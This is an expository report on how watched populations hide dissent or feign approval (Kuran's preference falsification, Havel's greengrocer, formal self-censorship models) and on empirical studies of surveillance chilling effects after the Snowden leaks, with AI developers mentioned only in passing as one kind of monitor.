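# How watched populations hide dissent and mislead those who watch them

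## What happens when people are watched and asked what they think

Governments commission opinion polls, employers survey their staff, and social media companies count what their users post and like. In each case, the people being studied know or suspect that they are being watched. Some keep an unwelcome opinion to themselves. Others profess an opinion they do not hold, which the economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification in 1987. Researchers have studied both habits mostly under dictatorships, where a wrong idea of what the public wants can get a ruler killed, but they have also found them on university campuses and among ordinary users of social media. These habits also matter to developers of AI systems, who train their systems on what people wrote and on the ratings people gave.

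### Private opinion and expressed opinion

In this report, a monitor is whoever observes a population and acts on what it records. It can be a government, an employer, a platform or an AI developer, and it need not mean any harm. A company that surveys its staff so it can treat them better can collect the same wrong answers as a secret police force.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, gives every person two preferences. The private preference is the position she would take in a secret ballot, and the public preference is the one she conveys to other people. In his model, positions run from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's). Write x for a person's private position and y for her public one. Somebody with x = 0.8 who declares y = 0 is falsifying her preference, and the distance between x and y measures by how much. Political power in the model depends on a weighted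 sum of what everyone declares,

Y = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … ,

where the weights w add up to 1 and a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village. The x's appear nowhere in that sum. A monitor can add up declarations all day and still not have them.

Kuran calls the distribution of private preferences "private opinion" and the distribution of declared preferences "public opinion". Newspapers use "public opinion" for the results of anonymous polls, so "expressed opinion" is a clearer name for what people say or show when others can see it.

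People can feel pressure to hide their views even without a dictator, because friends can apply social pressure as well as policemen can. Kuran, in a 1995 book quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines a private preference as what a person would express in the absence of such pressures. Loury (1994), in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, describes a south Florida enclave where everyone hates Castro. A resident who even suggests studying whether to normalise relations with Cuba signals that he does not care what his neighbours think of him. Bocconi University's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* describes work by the economist Luca Braghieri, who found that concern for one's social image can make public statements up to 50 percent less informative.

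Self-censorship means withholding an opinion for fear of the consequences, while preference falsification means expressing an opinion one does not hold. Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, illustrate both with an imaginary country of ten people, where an interviewer asks each citizen how much confidence she has in the government. Citizens 5 and 8 self-censor by answering "don't know" although they hold definite negative views. Citizens 4 and 6 falsify their preferences by saying "quite a lot" when they have little confidence. Even a supporter can falsify, as Citizen 2 does by saying "a great deal" when she has quite a lot.

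Philosophers tend to use "self-censorship" more narrowly. Festenstein (2018), in *Self-Censorship for Democrats*, applies it only where a troubling power relationship explains the silence and the silent person is still partly responsible for it. Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, requires the silence to be voluntary, so a woman who hides her faith because she would otherwise burn at the stake is a victim of censorship and has not censored herself. Cook and Heilmann (2010), in *Censorship and two types of self-censorship*, distinguish people who respond to a public censor from people who hold back without one. These distinctions matter for deciding whom to blame but much less for the accuracy of a record, because the same answer is missing in every case. The wide sense (any withholding out of fear) is the useful one for that purpose. It includes mistaken fears. Elford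 imagines a student, Nathan, who keeps quiet because he believes false campus rumours that professors mark down certain political views.

### A thousand people

Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 people approve of their government and 600 disapprove. The monitor asks all of them what they think, and half of those who disapprove, 300 people, decide to hide it.

| What the 300 do | Say they approve | Say they disapprove | Give no answer | Approval among those who answer |
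|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 400 | 600 | 0 | 40% |
| Decline to answer | 400 | 300 | 300 | 57% |
| Claim to approve | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% |

If the 300 decline to answer, measured approval is 400/700, or 57%. If they claim to approve, it is 700/1,000, or 70%. More generally, let a be the true share of approvers and m the share of the whole population that hides its disapproval. Measured approval is a/(1 − m) if they stay silent and a + m if they claim to approve. False answers distort the figure more than silence does unless every disapprover hides, in which case both formulas give 100%. It also takes fewer false answers than refusals to make a minority look like a majority, in this case 101 rather than 201.

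Silence is also easier to detect than false answers. A monitor that counts the 300 blanks and trusts the 700 answers it has can work out that true approval lies between 40% and 70%. If it reports the result as 40% for, 30% against and 30% unknown, it does not overstate approval, though it still records only half of the opposition. If those 300 people answer falsely instead, the monitor has 1,000 completed forms and no reason to suspect any of them.

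Real cases are harder to interpret because nobody can see the first row of the table. Before Nicaragua's 1990 election, polls by several firms gave the ruling Sandinistas leads of between 16 and 36 points, according to the magazine Envío. The opposition candidate, Violeta Chamorro, then won by 54% to 40%, so even the closest of those polls missed the margin by 30 points. Caracas Chronicles' *How We're Like Nicaragua in 1990, and How We're Not* (2012) recalls the result as a favourite talking point of Venezuela's opposition, who took it as proof that people lie to pollsters. Perhaps people did lie, but Envío also suggests that the pollsters may have done poor work or that something may have changed people's minds late on. The totals alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

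### Hard cases

A voter whose favourite candidate has no chance of winning may vote for another. Her ballot misstates her first choice, but she is not falsifying her preference in Kuran's sense, because nobody can see her vote and she is not yielding to anyone's disapproval. When there are three or more options, even a perfectly secret count can therefore differ from what people want, which is a small weakness in using the secret ballot as a measure. The problem does not arise in Kuran's model, which has two parties, because a voter choosing between two options gains nothing by voting against the one she prefers.

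A doctor who tells a dying patient that he looks better is concealing a fact out of kindness. She has no preference of her own to disguise. Festenstein would call this kind of concealment tact. The case would be different if she kept quiet to save her job because the hospital's director disliked hearing about bad outcomes.

A person with no opinion causes more trouble in practice. Citizen 0 in Shen and Truex's imaginary country says "don't know" because she does not know, but her answer looks the same as those of Citizens 5 and 8, who are hiding their opinions. If 100 of the 300 blanks in the table came from people like her, a monitor that took every blank as a sign of fear would overcount its opponents. If Citizen 0 got nervous and said "quite a lot", she would be falsifying, because she would be expressing a preference she does not have.

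The hardest case is the person who has come to believe the official line. Elford contrasts two people under pressure to condemn atheism. Deborah remains an atheist but says nothing, to avoid her peers' disapproval. Hercule has had the message repeated to him until he believes it. What happened to Hercule may well be worse, but his answer to a survey is accurate because he has no dissent to hide.

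Many people are probably somewhere between Deborah and Hercule. Przeworski (2022), in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, tells a Polish joke about a party meeting at which everybody endorses the secretary's speech except Comrade Kowalski. Pressed for his opinion, Kowalski says he has one but is not sure he agrees with it. Przeworski, who lived under such regimes, doubts that either rulers or outside observers can tell which beliefs people are reporting when they say they support the party. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, go further and question whether a preference is a hidden inner state at all. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat beliefs and preferences as things people attribute to one another to know what to expect. If they are right, there may be no fact about what Kowalski thinks deep down. The distinction between private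 and expressed opinion can still hold, because Kuran's test only compares what a person would declare in secret with what the same person would declare when the answer is not secret.

### Censorship and propaganda

It is easy to confuse people hiding their dissent with censorship or propaganda, which the monitor carries out. Under censorship, people speak and the monitor deletes what they said. Under propaganda, the monitor changes what they think. All three can produce identical figures. If the 600 disapprovers in the example answer truthfully but a censor destroys 300 of their forms before publication, the newspapers will report 57% approval, just as if those 300 had kept silent. If the government instead persuades 300 disapprovers that it deserves their support, approval in the poll will be 70%, just as if they had lied.

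The monitor's knowledge differs in each case. The censor has read the forms it destroyed, so it can know the true figure even when the public does not. The successful propagandist's published figure of 70% is correct. The monitor misleads itself only when the public hides its views.

In practice the three mix. When a government punishes people for posts it has deleted, others learn not to write them. Part of its censorship then becomes self-censorship, and the government can no longer read what people are holding back. It is also hard to tell whether propaganda has worked, since people it has convinced and people it has only intimidated give the same answer.

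### An argument in five steps

Put together, these definitions support a chain of reasoning about what happens to a monitor that relies on its own record.

1. When people know that someone is watching, some of them hide their dissent.
2. The monitor's record therefore overstates approval.
3. The monitor does not correct for this.
4. It acts on the record in ways that make more people hide.
5. The hidden dissent persists, and it can surface suddenly.

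Each step can fail independently of the others, and there is at least some evidence of trouble for all five.

People may not be afraid, or may have nothing to hide. Shen and Truex used the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, and found that people in most authoritarian countries did not skip questions about the regime at unusually high rates, though China was a clear exception. The survey has no samples from places like North Korea, which limits the finding, but *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) also points to recent evidence that falsification may be more limited than scholars commonly assume. On the other hand, visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell at once after the news of American online surveillance in June 2013. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) uses this episode to illustrate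 its model of how people weigh speaking against punishment.

Hiding does not always inflate approval, either. If 200 of the 400 approvers in the example also kept quiet, perhaps because their colleagues despised the government, recorded approval would be 200 out of 500, or 40%, which is the true figure. People can also feign opposition. Kuran (1990), in *Private and Public Preferences*, points out that a man who joins a riot may have done so only because he thought it dangerous to stay out. In *Silence and Noise* (2026), 29% of participants said that they amplify their true opinions on social media. Loury adds that moderates drop out of an argument when they fear that others will take them for zealots, which leaves the debate more polarised than people's actual views.

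A monitor may know that people flatter it. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma", in which the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think and the more reason he has to feel insecure. Nicolae Ceauşescu seems to have been caught in it. In late 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting the cheers he had heard there in 1968, but the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal model to show that a sufficiently repressive ruler will discount the applause and send out his security forces regardless. The applause doesn't mislead him, but he still doesn't know what people think, and he pays for forces he may not need.

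A monitor that sees high approval might relax its grip rather than tighten it. It might tighten it because the remaining open critics look like a small fringe, which a ruler can punish without much risk. In June 1978, the Shah of Iran still believed that the demonstrators against him came from the fanatic edge of society. The monitor's tools can also lead to more repression. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how a state that represses speech more tightly gets less relevant data for training its censorship algorithms, which then get worse at recognising dissent, while citizens who know the risks censor themselves. A ruler can also allow some dissent, as in the model by Gehlbach and his co-authors, where partly competitive elections let some discontent show under controlled conditions.

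Kuran argues that a regime most people hate in private can look unshakeable until a minor shock leads a few of them to dissent openly and others follow. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. But hidden dissent can also fade, as people like Deborah turn into people like Hercule, and Przeworski cites counts that attribute only about one in eight breakdowns of authoritarian regimes to mass protest. Dissent can also be visible for decades and change nothing. Przeworski writes that most people in Communist Poland opposed the regime, but nobody thought it could fall while the Soviet army backed it. Their numbers began to matter only once it became clear that the Soviets would not or could not step in.

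## How a person decides between speaking and hiding

A person who disapproves of her government and knows it is watching can criticize it, say nothing, or pretend to approve. Each choice has drawbacks for her. Social scientists have tried to model these drawbacks to work out who will speak, who will hide, and what changes when the government watches more closely or punishes more harshly.

### Three things to weigh

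In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Timur Kuran names three things a person weighs when she declares an opinion. The economist Eric Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, explains them with a scale of positions from 0 to 100. Intrinsic utility is what the outcome is worth to her, and it is highest if society settles on the position she really wants, for example 30. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of speaking her mind, which Kuran assumes also peaks at 30. Reputational utility depends on how other people treat her for what she says. If they are kindest to those who say 70, it peaks at 70. Someone who cares little about her reputation will say 30. Someone who cares little about expressing herself, and doubts that she can affect the outcome, will say 70. Most people will probably say something in between.

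In his 1989 model, Kuran leaves out the worth of the outcome. In a country of a million equally influential people, one person's declaration can shift the total by at most a millionth, so she takes the outcome as given. That leaves two terms:

V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|).

As before, x is her private position and y is her public one. R is the reward for being known to hold y, and it grows with the number of people who already back the same side. N is the value of her integrity. It is highest when y equals x and falls as the gap widens, so a radical loses more by feigning approval than a mild critic does.

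As an illustration with numbers that are not Kuran's, suppose 90% of people openly back the government, the reward for joining a side equals its share of support, and integrity is worth 1 minus the gap between a person's private and public positions. A woman with x = 0.8 gets 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 from backing the government and 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 from backing the opposition. Stating her exact position would give her 1.0, because Kuran assumes that neither side rewards independents. She therefore backs the government in public, though she would vote against it in secret. Her neighbour with x = 1 gets 0.9 from backing the government and 1.1 from opposing it, so he speaks out.

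Kuran's evidence for the integrity term comes from Iran. An earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock assumes that people care only about rewards and punishments, so they should change sides as soon as they would be better off doing so. Many of the Shah's supporters went over to Ayatollah Khomeini as the Shah weakened, but not all at once, and some held out at great risk even after he had fallen. Kuran argues that the keenest monarchists held out longest because they found it hardest to pretend. That is plausible, although some of them may have been too closely tied to the old regime for the new one to welcome them.

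### The greengrocer

In *The Power of the Powerless*, the Czech playwright Václav Havel imagines the manager of a fruit and vegetable shop who puts a sign in his window reading "Workers of the world, unite!" Headquarters delivered the sign along with the onions and carrots. The manager has hardly thought about how the workers of the world might unite. He displays the sign because everyone does and because refusing could mean trouble.

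Kuran's three considerations fit Havel's greengrocer well. One sign more or less will not change who governs Czechoslovakia. If he stops displaying it and begins to say what he thinks, he will lose his post and be moved to the warehouse for less pay. He will also lose his holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may not get into higher education. Displaying the sign causes him little inner discomfort. Havel explains that he would be ashamed to display a sign saying "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", even though it would be true, but the official slogan lets him ask what is wrong with the workers of the world uniting. A monitor can get compliance more easily by asking for statements that people can half believe.

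Havel argues that the sign shows that the greengrocer knows what he must do and does it. Customers look past it to see whether the shop has tomatoes. A regional party secretary who counted the signs in a town would learn how many shopkeepers follow instructions, but almost nothing about how they would vote in secret.

Havel gives one person's choice more importance than Kuran's model does. In Havel's view, the regime has to punish the greengrocer because his refusal has shown everyone else that refusing is possible. In Kuran's model, each person who speaks out also affects others, by changing their rewards for speaking or staying silent, but nobody considers that effect when deciding what to say.

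### Why speak up, and why does anyone mind?

Rasmusen objects that Kuran neglects people's wish to influence the decision. A single speech may settle the question in a small group, unlike a single vote in a presidential election, which hardly matters. Someone who wants to sway the result may exaggerate her views or play them down, even if this does some damage to her reputation. In a staff survey with thirty respondents, an employee who would like slightly better pay has a reason to report that she is miserable. Her employer's record would then overstate discontent, whereas fear would lead it to understate discontent.

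Golman (2020), in *Acceptable Discourse*, argues that people care about one another's opinions because opinions are evidence of values. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American might have opposed the war because he doubted that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, or because he disliked America. Listeners could not easily tell which. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 oppose the war because they dislike America, and 200 patriots oppose it because they doubt the weapons exist. If all 300 speak, a listener will put the chance that an opponent who speaks is anti-American at one in three. If 180 of the patriots fall silent, the chance rises to 100 in 120, or 83%, so each patriot who goes quiet makes speaking riskier for the others. If only 10 people in the town disliked America, the chance would be about 5% with all the opponents speaking. Golman's model likewise predicts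 less pressure to conform when more people hold the approved values.

This explanation fits neighbours and colleagues better than it fits the greengrocer's superiors. In Havel's account, most of those who punish him for taking down the sign do so without real conviction, because others expect it of them or to prove their own loyalty.

The people in Golman's model want esteem and authenticity, so the model does not address the objection about influence. Golman notes that an earlier model by Morris (2001), in which a single expert does want to influence a decision, leads to different predictions.

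### Who defies a monitor that can punish

In *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, Joshua Daymude, Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest replace Kuran's two competing parties with a single monitor that punishes dissent. Their model has six quantities.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | Desired dissent | How much a person would dissent if it were safe, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
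| a | Expressed dissent | How much she shows, from 0 to δ | Her choice |
| β | Boldness | How much she minds showing less than she wants | 2 |
| τ | Tolerance | The most dissent the monitor allows | 0.2 |
| ν | Surveillance | The chance that the monitor notices even the mildest act | 0.5 |
| ψ | Severity | The size of the punishment | 1 |

The monitor notices an act with probability ν + (1 − ν)a, so open dissent is easier to spot than a hint. In the example it notices an act of 0.2 with probability 0.6 and an act of 1 every time. The person's payoff is

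β(1 − δ + a) − punishment.

This equals β − β(δ − a) − punishment. The middle term is her boldness (β) times the gap between what she wants to show (δ) and what she does show (a). It corresponds to Kuran's inner cost. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that this cost varies from person to person. Here it can vary with β, whereas Kuran's 1989 model gives everyone the same function.

Suppose the punishment is uniform, meaning that every offence the monitor notices brings the same penalty ψ, however small the offence. A government that bars every reporter it considers hostile punishes this way. People who want to express no more than 0.2 of dissent can do so without risk, so they comply.

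Anyone who wants more can stop at 0.2 or cross the line. Once she has crossed it, each further unit of dissent is worth β to her and adds only (1 − ν)ψ to the punishment she can expect. If β is the larger of the two, she may as well go all the way to δ. If it is smaller, she should never have crossed. So she compares stopping at τ with showing all of δ, and she defies the monitor when

β(δ − τ) > ψ(ν + (1 − ν)δ).

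The left side is what she gains by speaking fully, and the right side is the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting it. Solving for δ gives the cut-off:

δ > (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ) = (0.4 + 0.5) / (2 − 0.5) = 0.6.

A person with desired dissent 0.5 gets 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 from showing only 0.2 and 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 from speaking fully, so she censors herself. A person with desired dissent 0.7 gets 1.0 from showing only 0.2 and 1.15 from speaking fully, so he shows all 0.7.

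If severity doubles to 2, the cut-off rises to 1.4. Desired dissent cannot exceed 1, so nobody shows more than 0.2. Defiance already ends at severity 1.6, where the cut-off reaches 1.

Surveillance has a weaker effect in this example. With severity at 1, raising ν from 0 to 1 moves the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.7. That silences many people in the middle but not the most determined dissenters, whose acts the monitor would have noticed anyway.

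Less intuitively, tolerating a little dissent can quieten someone whom a complete ban did not. If the monitor tolerates nothing, the cut-off is 0.33, and the person with desired dissent 0.5 is above it and shows all of her dissent. If the monitor raises its tolerance to 0.2, she shows only 0.2, because the safe option is now good enough for her.

The same formulas apply when people can only guess at the monitor's settings. Someone with desired dissent 0.7 who wrongly believes that severity is 2 will show only 0.2. Like Nathan, who believed the campus rumours, she overestimates the danger she is hiding from.

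### When the punishment grows with the offence

The pattern reverses if the monitor punishes in proportion to how far a person oversteps, as with speeding fines. The punishment is now ψ(a − τ). Small offences are cheap as well as hard to spot, while large ones are expensive and easy to spot. Expected punishment is the product of the two, so it climbs faster and faster as dissent increases:

ψ(a − τ)(ν + (1 − ν)a).

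At severity 2, with the other values unchanged, the expected punishment is a² + 0.8a − 0.2. As a person expresses more dissent, her expected punishment rises at a rate of 2a + 0.8 per unit, while the benefit to her rises at a constant rate of β = 2. At a = 0.3 the punishment rises at a rate of 1.4, so she gains by saying more. At a = 0.9 the rate is 2.6, so she would do better to say less. The two rates are equal at a = 0.6. People who want to express less than 0.6 therefore say everything they want to say, and people who want to express more stop at 0.6.

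| Desired dissent | Shown under uniform punishment, severity 1 | Shown under uniform punishment, severity 2 | Shown under proportional punishment, severity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

These patterns would mislead a monitor in different ways. Under uniform punishment at severity 1, the monitor's record contains mild grumblers and loud radicals with nobody in between, so the opposition looks smaller and more extreme than it is. Under proportional punishment at severity 2, the record shows every critic but makes the angriest look moderate. In both cases, many people express the same level of dissent, which might suggest to a careful analyst that they are holding back.

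The reversal depends on imperfect surveillance. If the monitor sees everything, proportional punishment rises in a straight line with dissent, and the amount of dissent a person wants to express no longer affects the choice between speaking and hiding. People whose boldness at least equals the severity of punishment express all the dissent they want to, and everyone else stops at the tolerated level.

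If China tolerates little dissent and punishes it severely but in proportion, as the researchers assume, the model predicts that people will mostly express mild dissent. The researchers offer the Chinese "lying flat" meme of 2021 as an example. It expressed disaffection with hustle culture and stayed largely online, where the stakes were low. The meme illustrates the model but does not test it. Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026) explains that the researchers have no data for a test because nobody can tell what people would have said without an authority over them. The model also leaves out people who support the authority, and it does not let expressed dissent fall below zero, so the greengrocer could leave his window bare but could not put up a slogan he does not believe. The model therefore describes self-censorship better than preference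 falsification.

### A monitor that adjusts its policy

The monitor in the model wants to minimize both the total dissent people express and the burden of punishing them. It can always reduce both to zero by tolerating no dissent, detecting all of it, and threatening a punishment so large that nobody dares to speak. If everyone has boldness 2, any uniform punishment above 2 is enough. Since nobody offends, the monitor never has to carry out the threat. This works only if people believe the threat, and it is made easier by the model's assumption that surveillance places no burden on the monitor.

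A real government doesn't know everyone's boldness and may be unable to introduce such a policy overnight. The researchers therefore simulated a monitor that adjusts its policy by trial and error. In each round it picks tolerance, surveillance or severity at random, changes it slightly, and keeps the change unless the monitor's total costs go up. The simulated population has 100,000 people, who differ in boldness and in how much they want to dissent.

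In one run, with an average boldness of 2 and uniform punishment, the monitor began with low tolerance but too little surveillance and severity to enforce it, so everyone dissented. Punishing nearly everyone would have taken too many resources, so the monitor loosened its rules, and by about round 250 it allowed all dissent. Then it began to lower its tolerance while raising surveillance and severity. The strongest dissenters toned down their dissent a little to stay within the limit, then a little more each time the limit fell. Punishments spiked around round 750, when only the boldest still defied the monitor. By round 5,000 almost all expressed dissent had gone, and the monitor punished hardly anyone.

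The researchers compare this to Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, when he invited criticism and then sent thousands of the critics to penal camps and labour exile. The order of events is similar, but the simulation is slower. The researchers assume a round lasts days or weeks. At a week per round, the simulated monitor takes almost five years to become fully permissive, and the whole run lasts 96 years. The monitor also has no plan, whereas Mao had his own reasons for encouraging criticism.

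Raising the population's average boldness from 2 to 8 prevented the monitor from finding a way to suppress dissent within 5,000 rounds. It kept trying different permissive policies instead. When many people are willing to defy the monitor, each small step towards harshness increases the burden of punishing people, so the monitor reverses it and never reaches the harsh policies that would have worked. Under proportional punishment, the dividing line between successful and failed suppression is an average boldness of about 1.2.

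The researchers conclude that early defiance, while the rules are still mild, can deter a monitor from going further. They cite the backlash against China's Green Dam filtering software in 2009 and against Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows. Public anger delayed both, but both came back in modified form. The simulations vary how bold people are but keep their boldness fixed throughout a run, so they do not compare early defiance with late defiance. The advice to act early is an inference from how the runs unfold, though a reasonable one.

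The researchers fix each person's desired dissent at the start of a run, so people want to dissent as much in round 5,000 as they did in round 1, even though the dissent the monitor records has fallen almost to zero. If severity then dropped to zero, everyone would express all the dissent they wanted to in the next round, because people in the model respond only to the current settings. A monitor that took the falling numbers as proof that it was winning people over would be wrong. But the researchers assumed that desired dissent stays fixed, so the model is no evidence that real people keep a hidden opinion for years.

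In the model, people can also influence one another. If everyone's desired dissent keeps moving towards the average of their neighbours', the whole population ends up at the same level. If nine people start at 0.1 and one at 1.0, all equally connected, they all finish at 0.19. That is just under the tolerance of 0.2 in the example, so the former radical no longer has any dissent to hide. Dissidents can pull the others their way only if they are far better connected than everyone else.

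### How hidden opinions can disappear

People who hide a preference usually also have to hide the facts behind it. If the greengrocer wants to pass for a loyal citizen, he has to stop telling customers that half the cabbages rot in the state depot. He may even have to praise the depot. Kuran calls this knowledge falsification. It also affects people who were never afraid, because it keeps those facts from them.

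*The Unthinkable and the Unthought* (Kuran, 1993) argues that public discussion becomes poorer when people misrepresent their beliefs, and that their private knowledge suffers too, since they learn much of what they know from public discussion. An idea that everybody treats as unthinkable can disappear from public discussion until nobody thinks it. Suppose the greengrocer has a daughter who grows up among the slogans and never hears about the cabbages, because her father thinks it safer not to tell her. As an adult, she may support the regime sincerely.

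The daughter need not be gullible to believe her elders' false declarations. Rasmusen points out that people often adopt other people's opinions because they trust their judgement, as when a group in a Korean restaurant lets one person choose the dishes. He complains that Kuran never fully works this into his three kinds of utility. This trust makes the damage from false declarations worse, because the daughter takes them as honest advice.

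Opinions can also change within one lifetime. Havel says the slogan helps the greengrocer hide from himself his low motives for obeying. In Golman's theory, people want to hold beliefs that let them say acceptable things, so they have a motive to avoid evidence that might lead them to other beliefs. He describes American supporters of the Iraq war who discounted the doubts of anyone who opposed it and concluded that everyone agreed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

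The monitor may not notice any of this. In the earlier example of a thousand people, if children who sincerely approve eventually replace the 300 who lied, recorded approval will stay at 70% but will have become accurate.

This should happen more easily with some opinions than with others. People depend on others for what they know about foreign trade or events before they were born, but they know firsthand that they queued two hours for bread. A few open dissenters, or news from abroad, can also keep people aware of the objections. The 300 people in the example who still admit their disapproval might therefore keep the others' children from growing up without hearing the objections.

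Havel is more confident that opposition will last. He believes that everyone keeps some longing for dignity and truth, and that a "hidden sphere" survives under the lies, where people will understand anyone who speaks honestly. He and Kuran could both be right, since a generation might keep a vague resentment after it has forgotten the arguments that once explained it. But that resentment would be much less definite than the private position x in Kuran's formula, which stays fixed until something reveals it. After two generations of silence, the government could win an honest majority in a secret ballot, partly with the votes of people who had never heard the case against it.

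## Evidence that surveillance makes people fall silent

The models in the previous section are based on the assumption that people say less when they believe someone is watching. This is hard to check because a person who decides not to post a complaint leaves no trace of that decision. Researchers therefore have to rely on comparisons. They can compare what a population says before and after news of surveillance, or they can remind one group about surveillance and compare it with a group that got no reminder.

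### Wikipedia before and after Snowden

On 6 June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence service. They described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from nine technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. According to the agency's slides, it had been collecting data from Microsoft since 2007, so only the public's knowledge was new. If people suddenly behaved differently that June, they were reacting to the belief that someone was watching rather than to the watching itself.

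Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or reading because they fear that someone may be watching or punish them. Jon Penney looked for one in *Chilling Effects* (2016) by counting visits to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs, suicide attacks and eco-terrorism. He took the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

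Penney also asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is below the midpoint of 3, so the typical worker leaned slightly towards reading the article anyway, though Penney considers the result noteworthy.

The simplest test is to compare averages. The articles drew about 2.78 million views a month before June 2013 and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19%. But the same thing would happen if interest had been declining steadily all along. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

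Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃P + error.

Y is the number of views in month t. D is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. P is 0 before the event and the number of months since the event afterwards. So β₁ is the monthly growth before the event, β₂ is the jump or drop when it happens, and β₃ is the change in monthly growth afterwards. A steady decline would affect β₁ and leave β₂ close to zero.

In Penney's main results, views had been growing by about 41,000 a month (β₁ = 41,421). They dropped by almost 700,000 (β₂ = −693,617), or 24% of the May 2013 total, and then kept falling by about 26,000 a month (β₁ + β₃, where β₃ = −67,513). Penney sees the drop as an immediate chilling effect and the new downward slope as a sign that the effect may have lasted.

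The claim about lasting effects depends heavily on the first trend line. A year after the drop, the formula puts monthly views 1.5 million below the level that trend predicts, a gap equal to more than half the articles' monthly views in May 2013. This gap is a loss only if the growth measured over 17 months would have continued for another year.

### What else could have moved the traffic

News events can outweigh every other influence on data like these. The article on Hamas drew 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Penney reasonably left it out of his main results. When it is included, the June drop is larger but the slope does not change significantly, so the evidence for a lasting effect disappears.

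He also ran the same analysis on groups of articles that should not worry anyone.

| Articles | Fall in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | 34% | Yes |
| The same, without "Hamas" | 24% | Yes |
| The 30 that raters found most sensitive | 26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security, mostly agencies | 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

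Traffic to Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in June 2013, perhaps because students had gone on holiday. After subtracting this, Penney finds a fall of about 10% for the terrorism articles. His data contain only one earlier June, so he cannot say much about what a normal June looks like.

The articles on domestic security are harder to use as a comparison. Their traffic fell by 19%, which Penney treats as no effect because the fall is not statistically significant. But the data are too noisy to rule out either no fall or a fall of 26%. When he corrects for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the last, the falls become 25% for the sensitive articles and 7% for the security ones. That is a better contrast, but the size of the correction shows how uncertain the comparison is.

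The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's care but points out that he counted only visits from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. This gradual move would not cause a sudden drop in one month, but it could easily contribute to a downward slope. Penney notes that Wikipedia's total traffic kept growing after June, but that total includes visits from phones.

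None of these comparisons rules out another possible cause, the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. Many people probably read about terrorism that spring and had lost interest by the summer, whether or not they had heard of Snowden. Readership of articles about bridges would show no such rise and fall.

### Google searches

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied the same event by tracking Google searches for 282 terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list, 101 were embarrassing but of no interest to a security service, and 50 were the year's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term by how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend.

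Searches for terms that raters thought could get someone in trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% after the leaks. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell by less, and mostly outside the United States. Marthews and Tucker also controlled for news coverage and checked their analysis by repeating it with other dates, which partly answers the kind of objection Boston raises against Penney.

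Their main difficulty is that Google publishes an index from 0 to 100 of a term's popularity relative to all searches, rather than the number of searches. A term can fall in the index because people are searching more for other things. The 10% therefore cannot be turned into a number of searches that people decided not to make.

An earlier version of the study found a fall of about 5%. Describing it in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker concedes that there were many reasons to expect no effect. The statistician Thomas Lumley (2014), in *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, noticed that searches in the other sensitive categories had fallen by a similar amount. He wrote that either something else was going on or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn. In the 2015 version, the fall in the United States was mainly in terms that sounded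 risky to the government, which answers his objection for that country but not fully for the others.

People may also have moved their searches elsewhere. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, grew quickly after June 2013. Marthews and Tucker consider this too small to matter, since by the end of the year it handled only 0.4% as much traffic as Google. But if people switched only for sensitive searches, such as those about dirty bombs, Google's traffic for those terms would fall by much more than that share suggests. These people could still look up whatever they wanted, but anyone monitoring Google's records would miss the searches they were looking for.

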